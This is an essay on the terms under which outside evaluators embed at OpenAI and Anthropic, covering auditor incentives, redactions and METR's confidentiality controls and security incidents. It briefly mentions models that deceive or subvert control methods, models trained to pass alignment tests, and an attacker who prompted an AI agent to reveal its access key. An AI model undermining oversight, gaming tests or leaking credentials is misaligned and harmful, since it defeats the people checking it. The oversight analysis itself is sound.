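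A bank examiner also has rules to apply, whereas Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature for this reason. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could check, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. A company may report good results on alignment tests only because its training taught the model to do well on those tests.

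If Cotra is right, an evaluator inside a company will mostly be exercising judgement, and both access and expertise help with this. EconoTimes reports a similar view from Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, which is discussing an evaluator role with Anthropic. She said evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. But outsiders also have no standard for checking an evaluator's judgement, so they lose more when evidence is redacted than they would in an ordinary audit.

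### METR's principles for working with companies

METR set out its approach to risk assessment on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. Under its transparency rule, a company that controls some of the evidence can keep parts of it secret, but METR wants the right to tell readers whether the company made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the removed material.

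METR applies the rule in the acceleration assessment, which opens by stating Anthropic's redaction rights and includes a table of important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect, so readers can learn only a limited amount from this kind of disclosure.

METR promises to reduce its conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose any that remain in the relevant reports. It is funded by donations, though AI companies provide it with access to their models and the credits to run them. METR's rules govern its own conduct and cannot oblige a company to let it in, but they can set minimum terms that it insists on before signing an agreement. A shared overseer is in a better position to insist than an evaluator with one client, because a company that refuses terms its rivals have accepted will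 face pressure to explain why.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's version followed on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations with separate tasks: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI decides what access to give each organisation based on what its task needs. This can include saved versions of a model from different points in training, source code, training data and conversations with the researchers responsible.

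Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has sent six people to OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the team's subject as subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors under control. The team will study whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can elicit it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

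Apollo will publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which allow OpenAI to ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell the team unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

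Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has a smaller pilot of six weeks, starting in early December. It will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms in unusual detail:

- OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.
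- Transluce takes no fee, while OpenAI provides computing power, devices and workspace.
- Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.
- Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the complete findings, and Transluce can take concerns to it directly.

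The ban on publishing results about internal models is probably the most important of these restrictions. In September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before releasing it. Transluce can investigate at least one such model and report its findings to the board committee, but the public will hear only about models that have already been released.

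METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for doing well at tasks. METR can sample saved versions of the model and read records from training, testing and monitoring. It sets its own priorities within that run. The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

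Goodfire's researchers will instead study the internal workings of models to help monitor and debug training. Their work is mainly for OpenAI's own staff, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right. The work may well make the models safer, but an outsider who helps to build a system is in a poor position to assess it afterwards.

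Of these four organisations, only METR also has a team inside Anthropic. The two companies share METR as an organisation more than they share its people, because Anthropic's terms keep METR's other staff away from the work of the six people on that team. At Anthropic, METR can also look at nearly anything connected with risk, while at OpenAI it starts with one training run. Comparing the two companies would be harder from these assignments than from the Frontier Risk Report, in which METR assessed both over the same period.

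### Whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise

In September, Altman promised "employee-like access", but critics say OpenAI's agreements fall well short of that. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

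If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. This makes the evaluators much less useful to someone who wants to report a problem without management finding out. The approved list may also leave out people who know about a problem nobody thought to ask about. US examiners criticised outsourced compliance officers over a similar weakness, because they relied on records that the client had selected.

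OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to other employees and have a way to obtain official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the access is deep and covers the tools and models that matter most for judging safety claims.

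OpenAI has so far not kept Altman's promise, but the narrower access it has given outsiders is still useful. A limited investigation by experts can find more than a team with a company laptop and no clear task, and OpenAI has let outsiders into parts of its training process that few of them had seen before. Apollo, which had called for employee-equivalent access in September, evidently thought the narrower offer worth accepting in November. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The programme may fulfil those commitments, but they are much weaker than the pledge, so meeting them is no evidence that OpenAI still intends to do what Altman promised. The larger assessment that OpenAI and Transluce intend to begin in early 2027, with broader access, will be a better test of that intention.

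### The two companies' terms compared

| | Anthropic (METR's team) | OpenAI (four organisations) |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to the company's own risk assessment team, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Varies with the task; Apollo needs OpenAI's involvement to talk to employees not on an approved list |
| Publication | No veto | Apollo and Transluce publish reports; Transluce may not cover internal-only models, and Apollo needs attestation or independent proof of what employees say |
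| Redaction | Set categories, which Anthropic interprets; METR may object publicly | Confidential or non-public information, including evidence; Apollo and Transluce may explain the effect on their conclusions |
| Termination | No fixed end; the commitment to "ongoing" access is voluntary | Apollo's pilot ends after four months and Transluce's after six weeks |
| Power to stop anything | None | None; Transluce may take concerns to a board committee |

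Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published the conditions on which it could end an engagement early, a serious omission for anyone judging how independent the evaluators are. METR has nothing like a data protection officer's legal protection against dismissal. At Anthropic, its protection is mostly the bad publicity the company would face for dismissing it. Apollo and Transluce have the additional problem that OpenAI can decline to renew their engagements.

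The evaluators also have no part in decisions, as a safety officer would, and they don't seem to have even a data protection officer's right to advise. Neither company has announced that it must consult its evaluators before a large training run or a release, or give written reasons for going ahead against their advice. METR's six people at Anthropic may hear about such plans anyway, since they see much of what the risk team sees. But if they object, they can only try to persuade the staff around them and publish their objection, perhaps after the model is in use.

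## Who chooses and pays the overseer

A company that has given up its veto over an auditor's report can still choose who writes the next one. Under the White House Accord, each developer hires and pays its own outside auditor and may hire a different one the following year. An auditor who wants to be rehired therefore has a reason to be lenient without being asked. Even if auditors are honest, a company that can shop around, like the sponsors of medical studies, will tend to end up with a lenient one.

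*Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) notes that a commission of the American accounting profession concluded in 1978 that complete independence is impossible in practice for an auditor, since the client hires and pays the auditor. Economists have argued that an auditor with many clients depends little on any one of them. If they are right, a shared overseer should be more independent than an overseer with a single client. But a large accounting firm has thousands of clients, and only six companies signed the Accord.

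### DeAngelo's argument

The reassuring argument comes from two papers that the economist Linda DeAngelo published in 1981. One of them, *Auditor size and audit quality*, defines the quality of an audit as the probability, as judged by the market, that the auditor will discover a breach in the client's accounting and report it. A good auditor therefore needs both the skill to find a breach and the honesty to report it.

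Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, review the argument for why a client has power over its auditor. An auditor's first year with a client costs more than later years because the auditor has to learn how the business works. Audit firms competing for a new client therefore bid less than the first year will cost them and expect to recover the loss later, when their fees exceed their costs. They lose those later profits if the client changes auditors.

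However, an auditor that hides a fault to please one client risks losing the profits from its other clients, who may leave if the truth comes out. DeAngelo compared these profits to a "collateral bond", a deposit that the auditor forfeits if caught. A firm with many clients has more to lose than a firm with few, so it should be harder to corrupt.

Simunic and Stein objected that nobody had shown that auditing has a significant learning curve, and they found it unclear why a larger bond should make an auditor better at discovering faults. The second objection is rather important for AI, because having a lot to lose gives an overseer a reason to report a dangerous model but not the skill to recognise one. They also judged the early tests of whether large firms sold better audits "suggestive but inconclusive". In one test, share prices moved in the predicted direction when 51 companies switched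 between large and smaller auditors, but the movement was too small to rule out chance.

### How many clients would be enough

A simple model, with invented numbers, shows what the argument needs. Suppose that an overseer has N clients, all worth the same to it, and finds a serious fault at one of them. If the overseer reports the fault, it loses that client, at a cost of 1. If it hides the fault, there is a probability d that someone exposes it later. The overseer then loses the client anyway, together with a share s of the other N − 1 clients. Reporting pays when the expected cost of hiding is greater than the cost of reporting:

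d(1 + s(N − 1)) > 1

Suppose d is 0.3 and s is 0.8. With three clients, hiding has an expected cost of 0.78, so a self-interested overseer keeps quiet. With four, the expected cost is 1.02, which is just enough to make the overseer report. With six, it is 1.5. On these numbers, an overseer that served every signatory of the Accord would have a clear incentive to be honest.

But the other clients can read the report too. Some of them may decide that they would prefer an overseer who is less strict. Suppose that reporting the fault drives away a share b of the others. The condition becomes:

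d(1 + s(N − 1)) > 1 + b(N − 1)

If b is 0.2, each extra client adds 0.24 (0.3 × 0.8) to the expected cost of hiding and 0.2 to the cost of reporting, a difference of 0.04. With a single client, reporting costs 1 and hiding costs 0.3, so it takes 18 more clients to close the gap of 0.7. The overseer therefore needs 19 clients, and there aren't 19 frontier developers. If b were 0.24 or more, no number of clients would be enough.

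The model can also be turned round, to ask how likely exposure has to be before reporting pays.

| Clients | Needed chance of exposure if no other client leaves | Needed chance if a fifth of the others leave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reporting never pays | Reporting never pays |
| 2 | 56% | 67% |
| 4 | 29% | 47% |
| 6 | 20% | 40% |
| 19 | 6% | 30% |

For an overseer with six clients who dislike strictness, raising the chance of exposure from 30% to a little over 40% helps as much as adding 13 clients. Nobody can create 13 more frontier developers, so effort is probably better spent checking the overseer's findings.

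I would not lean on the exact figures, and s is the shakiest of them.

An accounting firm that loses its reputation loses clients because investors stop trusting the accounts it has signed. An AI developer that hired an auditor only to keep a promise might not care about the auditor's reputation, and might even prefer one with a record of leniency. If developers had nobody else to hire, they would have to keep a disgraced overseer, but also a strict one, at least where the law required them to have an overseer.

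### Arthur Andersen and Enron

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had about as much to lose as any auditor could. It audited more than 2,000 listed American companies, and its worldwide revenue was about $9.3 billion a year. Enron, the Houston energy company, paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services in 2000. The total, $52 million, was about 0.6% of Andersen's revenue.

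Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. Federal prosecutors indicted its auditor, Andersen, in March 2002 for obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm in June, and by the end of August it had given up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm. The risk of losing its business had not stopped Andersen from approving Enron's accounts.

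Part of the explanation is probably that Andersen's Houston office may have viewed Enron differently from the firm as a whole. Enron was the office's largest client, and the partner in charge of the audit had built a career on it. In February 2001, senior partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and decided to do so. One partner's notes of the meeting mention that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year. The following month, Andersen took Carl Bass, an internal accounting expert who had objected to some of Enron's methods, off Enron matters after Enron complained about him. Enron therefore had influence over who at Andersen examined it.

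Reynolds and Francis had measured this difference between firm and office shortly before the collapse, using 1996 data on 6,747 American companies. At each of the five biggest accounting firms, the largest client made up less than 0.2% of the combined sales of all the companies the firm audited. Within a local office, the average client made up about 8% of the office's total. Losing a big client could mean staff cuts in that office and lower pay for its partners.

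Yet Reynolds and Francis found that local audit offices were stricter with their larger clients. Among 2,439 companies in possible financial trouble, offices were more likely to warn that a company might not survive the year if it was one of their bigger clients. They also gave bigger clients less freedom to adjust reported earnings. Reynolds and Francis concluded that fear for the firm's reputation outweighed dependence on fees. In September 2000, Francis sent the study to the SEC, which was considering a ban on selling consulting services to audit clients.

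The study's result is compatible with Enron, because an average over thousands of audits can include a few disastrous ones, and the study did not examine consulting fees, which made up more than half of what Enron paid. But a regulator who relies on reputation should worry about the exceptions, which for AI may be the audits that matter. Andersen is also an imperfect test of DeAngelo's argument. The firm was indicted for shredding documents, so it might have lost fewer clients over a bad audit alone. Some of its auditors may also have convinced themselves that Enron's accounts were acceptable, whereas the auditor in DeAngelo's argument knows about the fault and decides whether to hide it.

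A shared overseer in AI could easily end up with the same problem as the Houston office. METR deals with several companies, but its separate team at Anthropic deals with only one. If a commercial auditor also gave each client a separate team, and paid each team according to the fees it brought in, every team would have the incentives of an auditor with a single client, however many clients the firm had. The firm could avoid this by not tying its teams' pay to any client's fees and by having people outside the team decide whether to keep the client.

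Even without separate teams, six clients are few. Reynolds and Francis cite an Australian auditing standard's suggested rule of thumb that an office should not regularly get more than 15% of its fees from one client. An auditor whose fees came equally from all six signatories would get nearly 17% from each.

### Donations, fees and a direct contract

METR takes no fees from AI developers. It is funded by donations from foundations, individuals and the UK government's AI Security Institute, plus a small contract to advise the European AI Office. It also refuses gifts that employees of frontier developers make or direct. However, AI companies give it free access to their models, which it uses for general research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Unlike access for testing, this general use is a subsidy, and METR would have to pay for it out of donations if a company withdrew it.

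The donations have drawn more criticism than the free access. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support supposedly independent evaluators. He asks how people would feel about a similar arrangement if the companies were BP and Shell. His follow-up post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), adds that a standard the evaluators wrote for themselves lets donors avoid disclosing their stakes in AI companies.

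METR can reply that it has many donors, that none of them can cancel its work at a particular company, and that it has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. This is a good answer to the suspicion that donors dictate its findings, but a weaker one to the demand for disclosure, especially from an overseer who compares rivals. A donor with a large stake in Anthropic and none in OpenAI would gain from a report that made Anthropic look like the safer of the two. Publishing major donors' holdings in AI companies would take little effort and let readers judge for themselves.

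A rule about donations also doesn't cover a salary that an evaluator might later earn from the developer. Bak-Coleman notes that one evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company. The checklist asked only whether evaluators worked for the company at the time, so the answer was "No".

Apollo Research takes the opposite approach to fees. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says the organisation generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price, at least until better mechanisms exist. It accepts no pay that depends on the outcome, and no grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in a company stays out of that company's evaluation.

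Apollo as an organisation has an interest in being hired again, and it can't recuse itself from that. Even if its fee for a report doesn't depend on the findings, its next contract might, if the client reads the report before deciding whether to renew. Apollo argues that it should charge because evaluation needs to grow into an established industry, which requires paying evaluators properly. This argument has some merit, since donations may not cover auditors for every frontier developer, and readers can understand a fee more easily than a chain of donors. A longer contract would reduce the pressure to please the client without giving up the fee.

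Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is harder to defend. Anthropic announced on 18 September that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would lead the evaluations, and that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said the money should come from pooled or government sources instead, but that neither exists yet.

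Accenture also has a business interest in Anthropic's success. It is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic (2025) had announced a joint business group the previous December, with training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. If Accenture reported that Claude was dangerous, its own consultants would find Claude harder to sell. On the day of the September announcement, AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, published an open letter titled *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter asks that evaluators have no "other significant commercial business" with the company they examine, and that they can count on funding even after unflattering findings. Accenture clearly fails the first condition.

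Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would bring in only about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue, which is around $70 billion a year. But Enron's share of Andersen's revenue was small too, and Faculty might depend on Anthropic much as Andersen's Houston office depended on Enron. A better defence of Accenture is that it isn't tied to one developer. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reports that Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic. That makes Accenture less likely to favour Anthropic over OpenAI, but it also gives Accenture a reason to be lenient with both.

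Rivals can also own part of each other's overseers. Bak-Coleman points out that Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. Neither company has said whether Anthropic still holds the stake or has any control over Goodfire. The evaluators' standard would require Goodfire to disclose a stake but would not bar it from the work. A small shareholding may be harmless, but OpenAI would have good reason to object if Anthropic could influence an organisation that studies the inside of OpenAI's models.

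Anthropic says it pays Accenture itself because no better system exists yet. That justifies starting this way, but not continuing for five years. Anthropic could give the money to outside trustees and let them choose the evaluator, even if no other developer joined. In January, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) had called in *Frontier AI Auditing* for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit, and for standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

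### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies stop choosing and paying their auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Gujarat requires a yearly environmental audit of plants with a high potential to pollute. Under the ordinary system, the plant hires an auditor, who measures its emissions and reports to the state's pollution regulator.

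Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator for two years to test an alternative. They published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Of 473 plants, they randomly chose 233 for the new system, while the other 240 carried on as before. For the chosen plants they made four changes:

- they assigned an auditor to each plant at random;
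- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- engineers from independent colleges went back to a random sample of the plants and repeated some of the measurements, a procedure known as back-checking;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

The ordinary system was largely corrupt. Auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but the back-checks found that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

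Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants that hadn't chosen them. This is a problem for DeAngelo's argument, because these auditors had the same reputation and the same total number of clients in both cases. The arrangement at each plant changed their behaviour. However, a reputation for honesty was probably worth little to an auditor in a market where so many reports were false.

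The experiment can't show which of the four changes had the largest effect, because the plants got all four together. The central fee was also higher than what plants had typically paid, so some of the improvement may have come from auditors being able to afford to do the job properly.

### What six developers could copy

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Each developer could pay a fixed contribution into a fund, perhaps in proportion to its spending on computing power, and the fund would pay the auditors regardless of what they found. In the model above, an overseer who keeps the same income after reporting a fault has no reason to hide it, as long as there is any chance the concealment would be exposed. This holds even with one client, so changing who pays could do more for honesty than sharing an overseer does.

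The developers should not run the fund. If the six jointly controlled the money, the auditor would in effect have one client, and a report that angered all of them could end its income. Outside trustees or a public body would have to control the fund instead. A government would have its own interests, though, and one that wants its national companies to win a race may not welcome a report that slows them down. Developers could also leave a voluntary fund as soon as they drew an auditor they disliked. Leaving would be more expensive if they had to pay several years' contributions in advance, and more embarrassing if the trustees had to announce every departure.

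Random assignment is harder with so few auditors. If only one organisation is competent to do the work, a draw is pointless. With three, a yearly draw would give each company a one in three chance of getting the same auditor again, so an auditor would gain little by pleasing its current client. But these auditors are not as interchangeable as people who measure smoke. A draw could send specialists in deception to a company whose most urgent problem is biological weapons, or send a team that has just left OpenAI to Anthropic. Trustees could instead choose each company's auditor after ruling out conflicts of interest. This would be less neutral than a lottery but would keep its main benefit, which is that the company doesn't choose. Anthropic has taken a small step in this direction by requiring its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve its external reviewers.

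Back-checks need at least two organisations, because an overseer can't usefully check itself. This is a reason not to give all six companies to one overseer. A second evaluator could rerun a random fifth of the first one's tests on a saved version of the same model. For numerical results, such as how often a model cheats on a task, this would work much as it did in Gujarat. It would work less well for a judgement that the risk of catastrophe is low, but the second evaluator could look at the same evidence and write down its own conclusion before seeing the first one's. Bonuses for agreement would be a bad idea for these judgements, since each evaluator may learn to guess what the other will say.

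The effect on pollution is least likely to carry over to the Accord. In Gujarat, the regulator could fine a plant that exceeded the limit or shut it down, so an honest report gave the plant a reason to clean up. Under the Accord, no public authority has to act on an honest report.

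## Keeping one company's secrets from its rivals

A developer that accepted an auditor it had neither chosen nor paid would still worry about which companies the auditor worked with next. An overseer who understands a company well enough to judge its safety also knows things that would help its competitors. The company can protect itself by showing the overseer less, or by showing a great deal but letting little of it become public, but both make the oversight less useful.

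### What a rival would want to know

In a post about its own security, METR (2026) sorts the company data it holds into four categories. The least sensitive is material it has already published, followed by unpublished results from public models, then results from private models and reasoning that customers can't see. The most sensitive category includes model architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents. Anthropic also treats information about the computing power it has and uses as commercially sensitive.

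Training methods are probably the most valuable secrets. Developers try many ideas that fail, so a rival who learned which idea worked could skip the failures. Such a secret may fit in a sentence. An evaluator could easily remember that a company had found a cheaper way to train models on long tasks, but nobody could memorise a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces.

A rival could use figures on compute to estimate how large the next model will be, and unreleased test results to see whether it was falling behind. A company that discovers it is behind may cut corners to catch up, so leaked test results could make AI less safe as well as cost a company money. A competitor that learns a release date can launch a week earlier, but the date has no value as a secret once the model is out.

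METR saw much of this information at Anthropic for its November assessment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there for over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the company's own use of AI.

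### Disclosure, theft and carry-over

One company's secret can reach a rival through a shared overseer in three ways. Someone at the overseer can disclose it, deliberately or accidentally. A thief can take it from the overseer's computers. Or a person who learned it at one company can draw on it while advising another, perhaps without meaning to. The third is the hardest to prevent because people can't choose to forget what they've learned.

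Suppose an evaluator learns at one developer that a certain way of rewarding models makes them cheat less. A month later, at a rival with a serious cheating problem, the evaluator asks whether the team has looked at its rewards. The evaluator hasn't described the first developer's method, but the rival's researchers now know where to look. Staying silent would avoid the leak but would also withhold good safety advice.

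British MPs have raised the same worry about a public official. In September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the government about Matt Clifford, who had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic. Clifford intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it involving AI. In the letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah asks what prevents the sharing, "intentional or otherwise", of valuable information obtained through ARIA, and whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal, which means stepping out of particular decisions. Recusal would keep Clifford out of a decision at ARIA, but he would still remember what he had learned there when he was working for Anthropic.

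### How METR guards what it knows

METR has published an unusually detailed description of its controls as of February 2026. The controls apply once a developer gives METR access to an unreleased model.

METR gives the model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they refer to the developer as the "playful-panda lab". METR then makes a secret copy of its testing and analysis code. Only the people working on that evaluation can open this copy, run the model and read its output. Information about the model's abilities, the timetable and the developer's identity also stays within this group, or silo.

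All information at METR has one of six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed. The level appears at the start of names in Slack, documents and other systems, so staff don't have to remember it. METR's software prevents staff from sharing a document outside the organisation unless someone has explicitly marked it for sharing.

Conversations are harder to control than documents, so each new METR employee has one-to-one training that includes practice answering sensitive questions in realistic settings. METR also warns staff about easy mistakes, such as putting a sensitive name in a calendar entry that appears on a meeting-room display, or betting on a public prediction market about something they may have inside knowledge of. Even confirming that METR does not have access to a model is a mistake, because people could then guess that a refusal to answer means it does. METR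 logs and reviews slips and near misses.

| Control | Effect on disclosure | Effect on theft | Effect on carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six confidentiality levels | Fewer slips | Staff know which material needs the most protection | None |
| Codenames | An eavesdropper learns less | Stolen notes are harder to interpret | None |
| Separate code copies | Fewer people see the work | A thief with one person's login gets less | None |
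| Project silos | Fewer people can leak | A thief with one person's login gets less | Fewer people carry the secret, but they still carry it |
| Mock questioning | Fewer slips under pressure | Little | None |
| Log of slips | Staff can learn from mistakes | Little | None, since people rarely notice it happening |

The silos come closest to dealing with carry-over, but they separate projects rather than the people who move between them. METR's description includes no waiting period before a researcher who has tested one developer's model can work on a rival's. Its staff may not use non-public information to comment on companies, and they should avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no lab is close to some capability. The evaluator who asked about rewards could have done so without breaking either rule.

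Apollo Research also shares sensitive information with as few people as is practical. It gives every new project the highest level of secrecy until someone makes the case for lowering it. This is a good default because a project that someone forgets to classify stays restricted.

### METR's two security incidents

In March 2026 a METR researcher, who had no access to sensitive data, was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The program on the server, written with AI, had a flaw that silently switched off its login check, so anyone on the internet could reach it for several days. METR found that an attacker had prompted an agent to reveal its access key for a developer's public models. Over three weeks the attacker used the key to consume credits worth about $600,000. METR was slow to notice because its own evaluations use a lot of computing, and because the developer had donated the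 credits, so there was no growing bill.

In early May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to search its public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into giving up their credentials. Meanwhile, a bug had exposed a database of unpublished evaluation data through METR's public website. The database should have contained nothing sensitive, but it included some data from sensitive models. METR took the service down during the attack and restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher eventually found the bug. The attackers had probed the same entry point in passing, but METR saw no sign that they had discovered the bug or obtained any private data.

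METR's barriers worked in March because the researcher whose key was stolen had no access to anything more valuable. They would not have helped in May, because the data was already outside them. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones and set up alerts for unusual use of its keys. It deserves credit for publishing such a frank account, although several AI companies saw the post before publication and their feedback led to minor wording changes.

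A large developer can presumably spend far more on security than a non-profit evaluator, so a thief who wants the developer's secrets may find the evaluator an easier target. An evaluator with several clients is also a more rewarding target.

### What companies fear from a shared auditor

Accountants have a professional duty to keep their clients' information confidential, but that isn't enough for some clients. When two accounting firms merged in 1989 to form Ernst & Young, one audited Coca-Cola and the other PepsiCo, so the new firm gave up PepsiCo as a client.

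*Proprietary Information Spillovers and Supplier Choice* (2015), by the accounting researcher Daniel Aobdia, found that companies with valuable information to protect tend to avoid audit firms that also serve their competitors. *Client Concerns about Information Spillovers from Sharing Audit Partners* (2022), by Jung Koo Kang, Clive Lennox and Vivek Pandey, found that rivals also tend to avoid sharing an audit partner, the senior accountant who leads an audit.

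These two studies are evidence that companies fear leaks, but the companies may be wrong. *Shared Auditors in Mergers and Acquisitions* (2016), by Dan Dhaliwal and colleagues, comes closer to measuring whether leaks happen. It compares takeovers in which the buyer and the target had the same audit firm with takeovers in which they didn't. Buyers that shared an auditor with the target paid a smaller premium over the target's market price, and the difference was larger when the same local office audited both companies. One would expect this if the buyer learned something useful through the auditor, but nobody observed that happening. A shared auditor may also make the two companies' accounts easier to compare, which would explain why such deals go more smoothly but is a weaker explanation for why the buyer gets the better price.

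AI developers already seem to behave somewhat like audit clients. Anthropic and OpenAI both accept METR, but under Anthropic's terms, the rest of METR's staff have no access to the work of the team assigned to Anthropic. The finding about local offices suggests that this separation may not be enough. METR is small enough that people on different teams probably know each other well, and a colleague can learn something from a change of mood or a cancelled holiday.

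### PwC Australia

Audit clients' fears looked more reasonable after a scandal at the Australian branch of PwC, one of the four largest accounting firms. Peter Collins, a tax partner, advised the Australian Treasury on planned laws against tax avoidance by multinational companies. He had signed agreements to keep the plans confidential, but he passed information to colleagues, and PwC used it to win work advising multinationals on how to respond to the new rules.

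The main law took effect in January 2016, but the public learned of the leak only in January 2023, after the tax advisers' regulator had sanctioned Collins and found that PwC had not properly managed its conflicts of interest. The firm's chief executive stepped down that May. Later that year, PwC sold its government consulting business for one Australian dollar.

The people at PwC who leaked the Treasury's secrets did so deliberately and stood to profit, so codenames would have done little to stop them. PwC had customers who would pay for the information. METR does not sell advice to AI companies, so its staff have less to gain from a leak. The risk is greater at Accenture, which evaluates Anthropic's models and also has a commercial partnership with OpenAI. If its evaluators knew that one developer was about to release a much better model, its consultants would want that information to decide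 which customers to call.

PwC eventually faced severe consequences, but about seven years late. An AI developer whose training method leaked might lose its lead within months, and punishment years later would not restore it. The prospect of punishment would still deter some people if they expected someone to trace the leak.

### What secrecy cost in November

For METR's November assessment, Anthropic let METR see the evidence, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. METR quotes the company as saying that it removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

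The public did get METR's conclusion, which was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Bot Mutiny also gives the published benchmark results behind the estimate:

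| Calculation from benchmark scores | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate using models from all developers | 1.4 times |

A reader with only these numbers could reasonably believe that research had barely sped up or that it had nearly tripled in speed. The reader has to rely on METR's judgement of the rest of the evidence to conclude with any confidence that research was "about twice as fast".

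METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to put it together. Readers therefore lose more by relying on a summary than they would if the evidence had pointed clearly in one direction, because other experts might well have reached a different answer if they had been able to see it.

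Redactions don't always matter this much. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, METR's Lucas Sato listed what the published report left out, including some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances. None of it affected the conclusions. The METR review of Anthropic's misalignment risks by Jurkovic and colleagues, published in October, contained no redactions, but it drew only on the company's internal Risk Report. The more an evaluator sees, the more a company will want to remove, so deeper access can produce a better judgement that outsiders find harder to check.

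METR started this assessment two months before Anthropic announced its narrower redaction rules, so future assessments may be more open. But evidence about the pace of a company's research will often contain commercial secrets, so much of it may still be redacted under the new rules.

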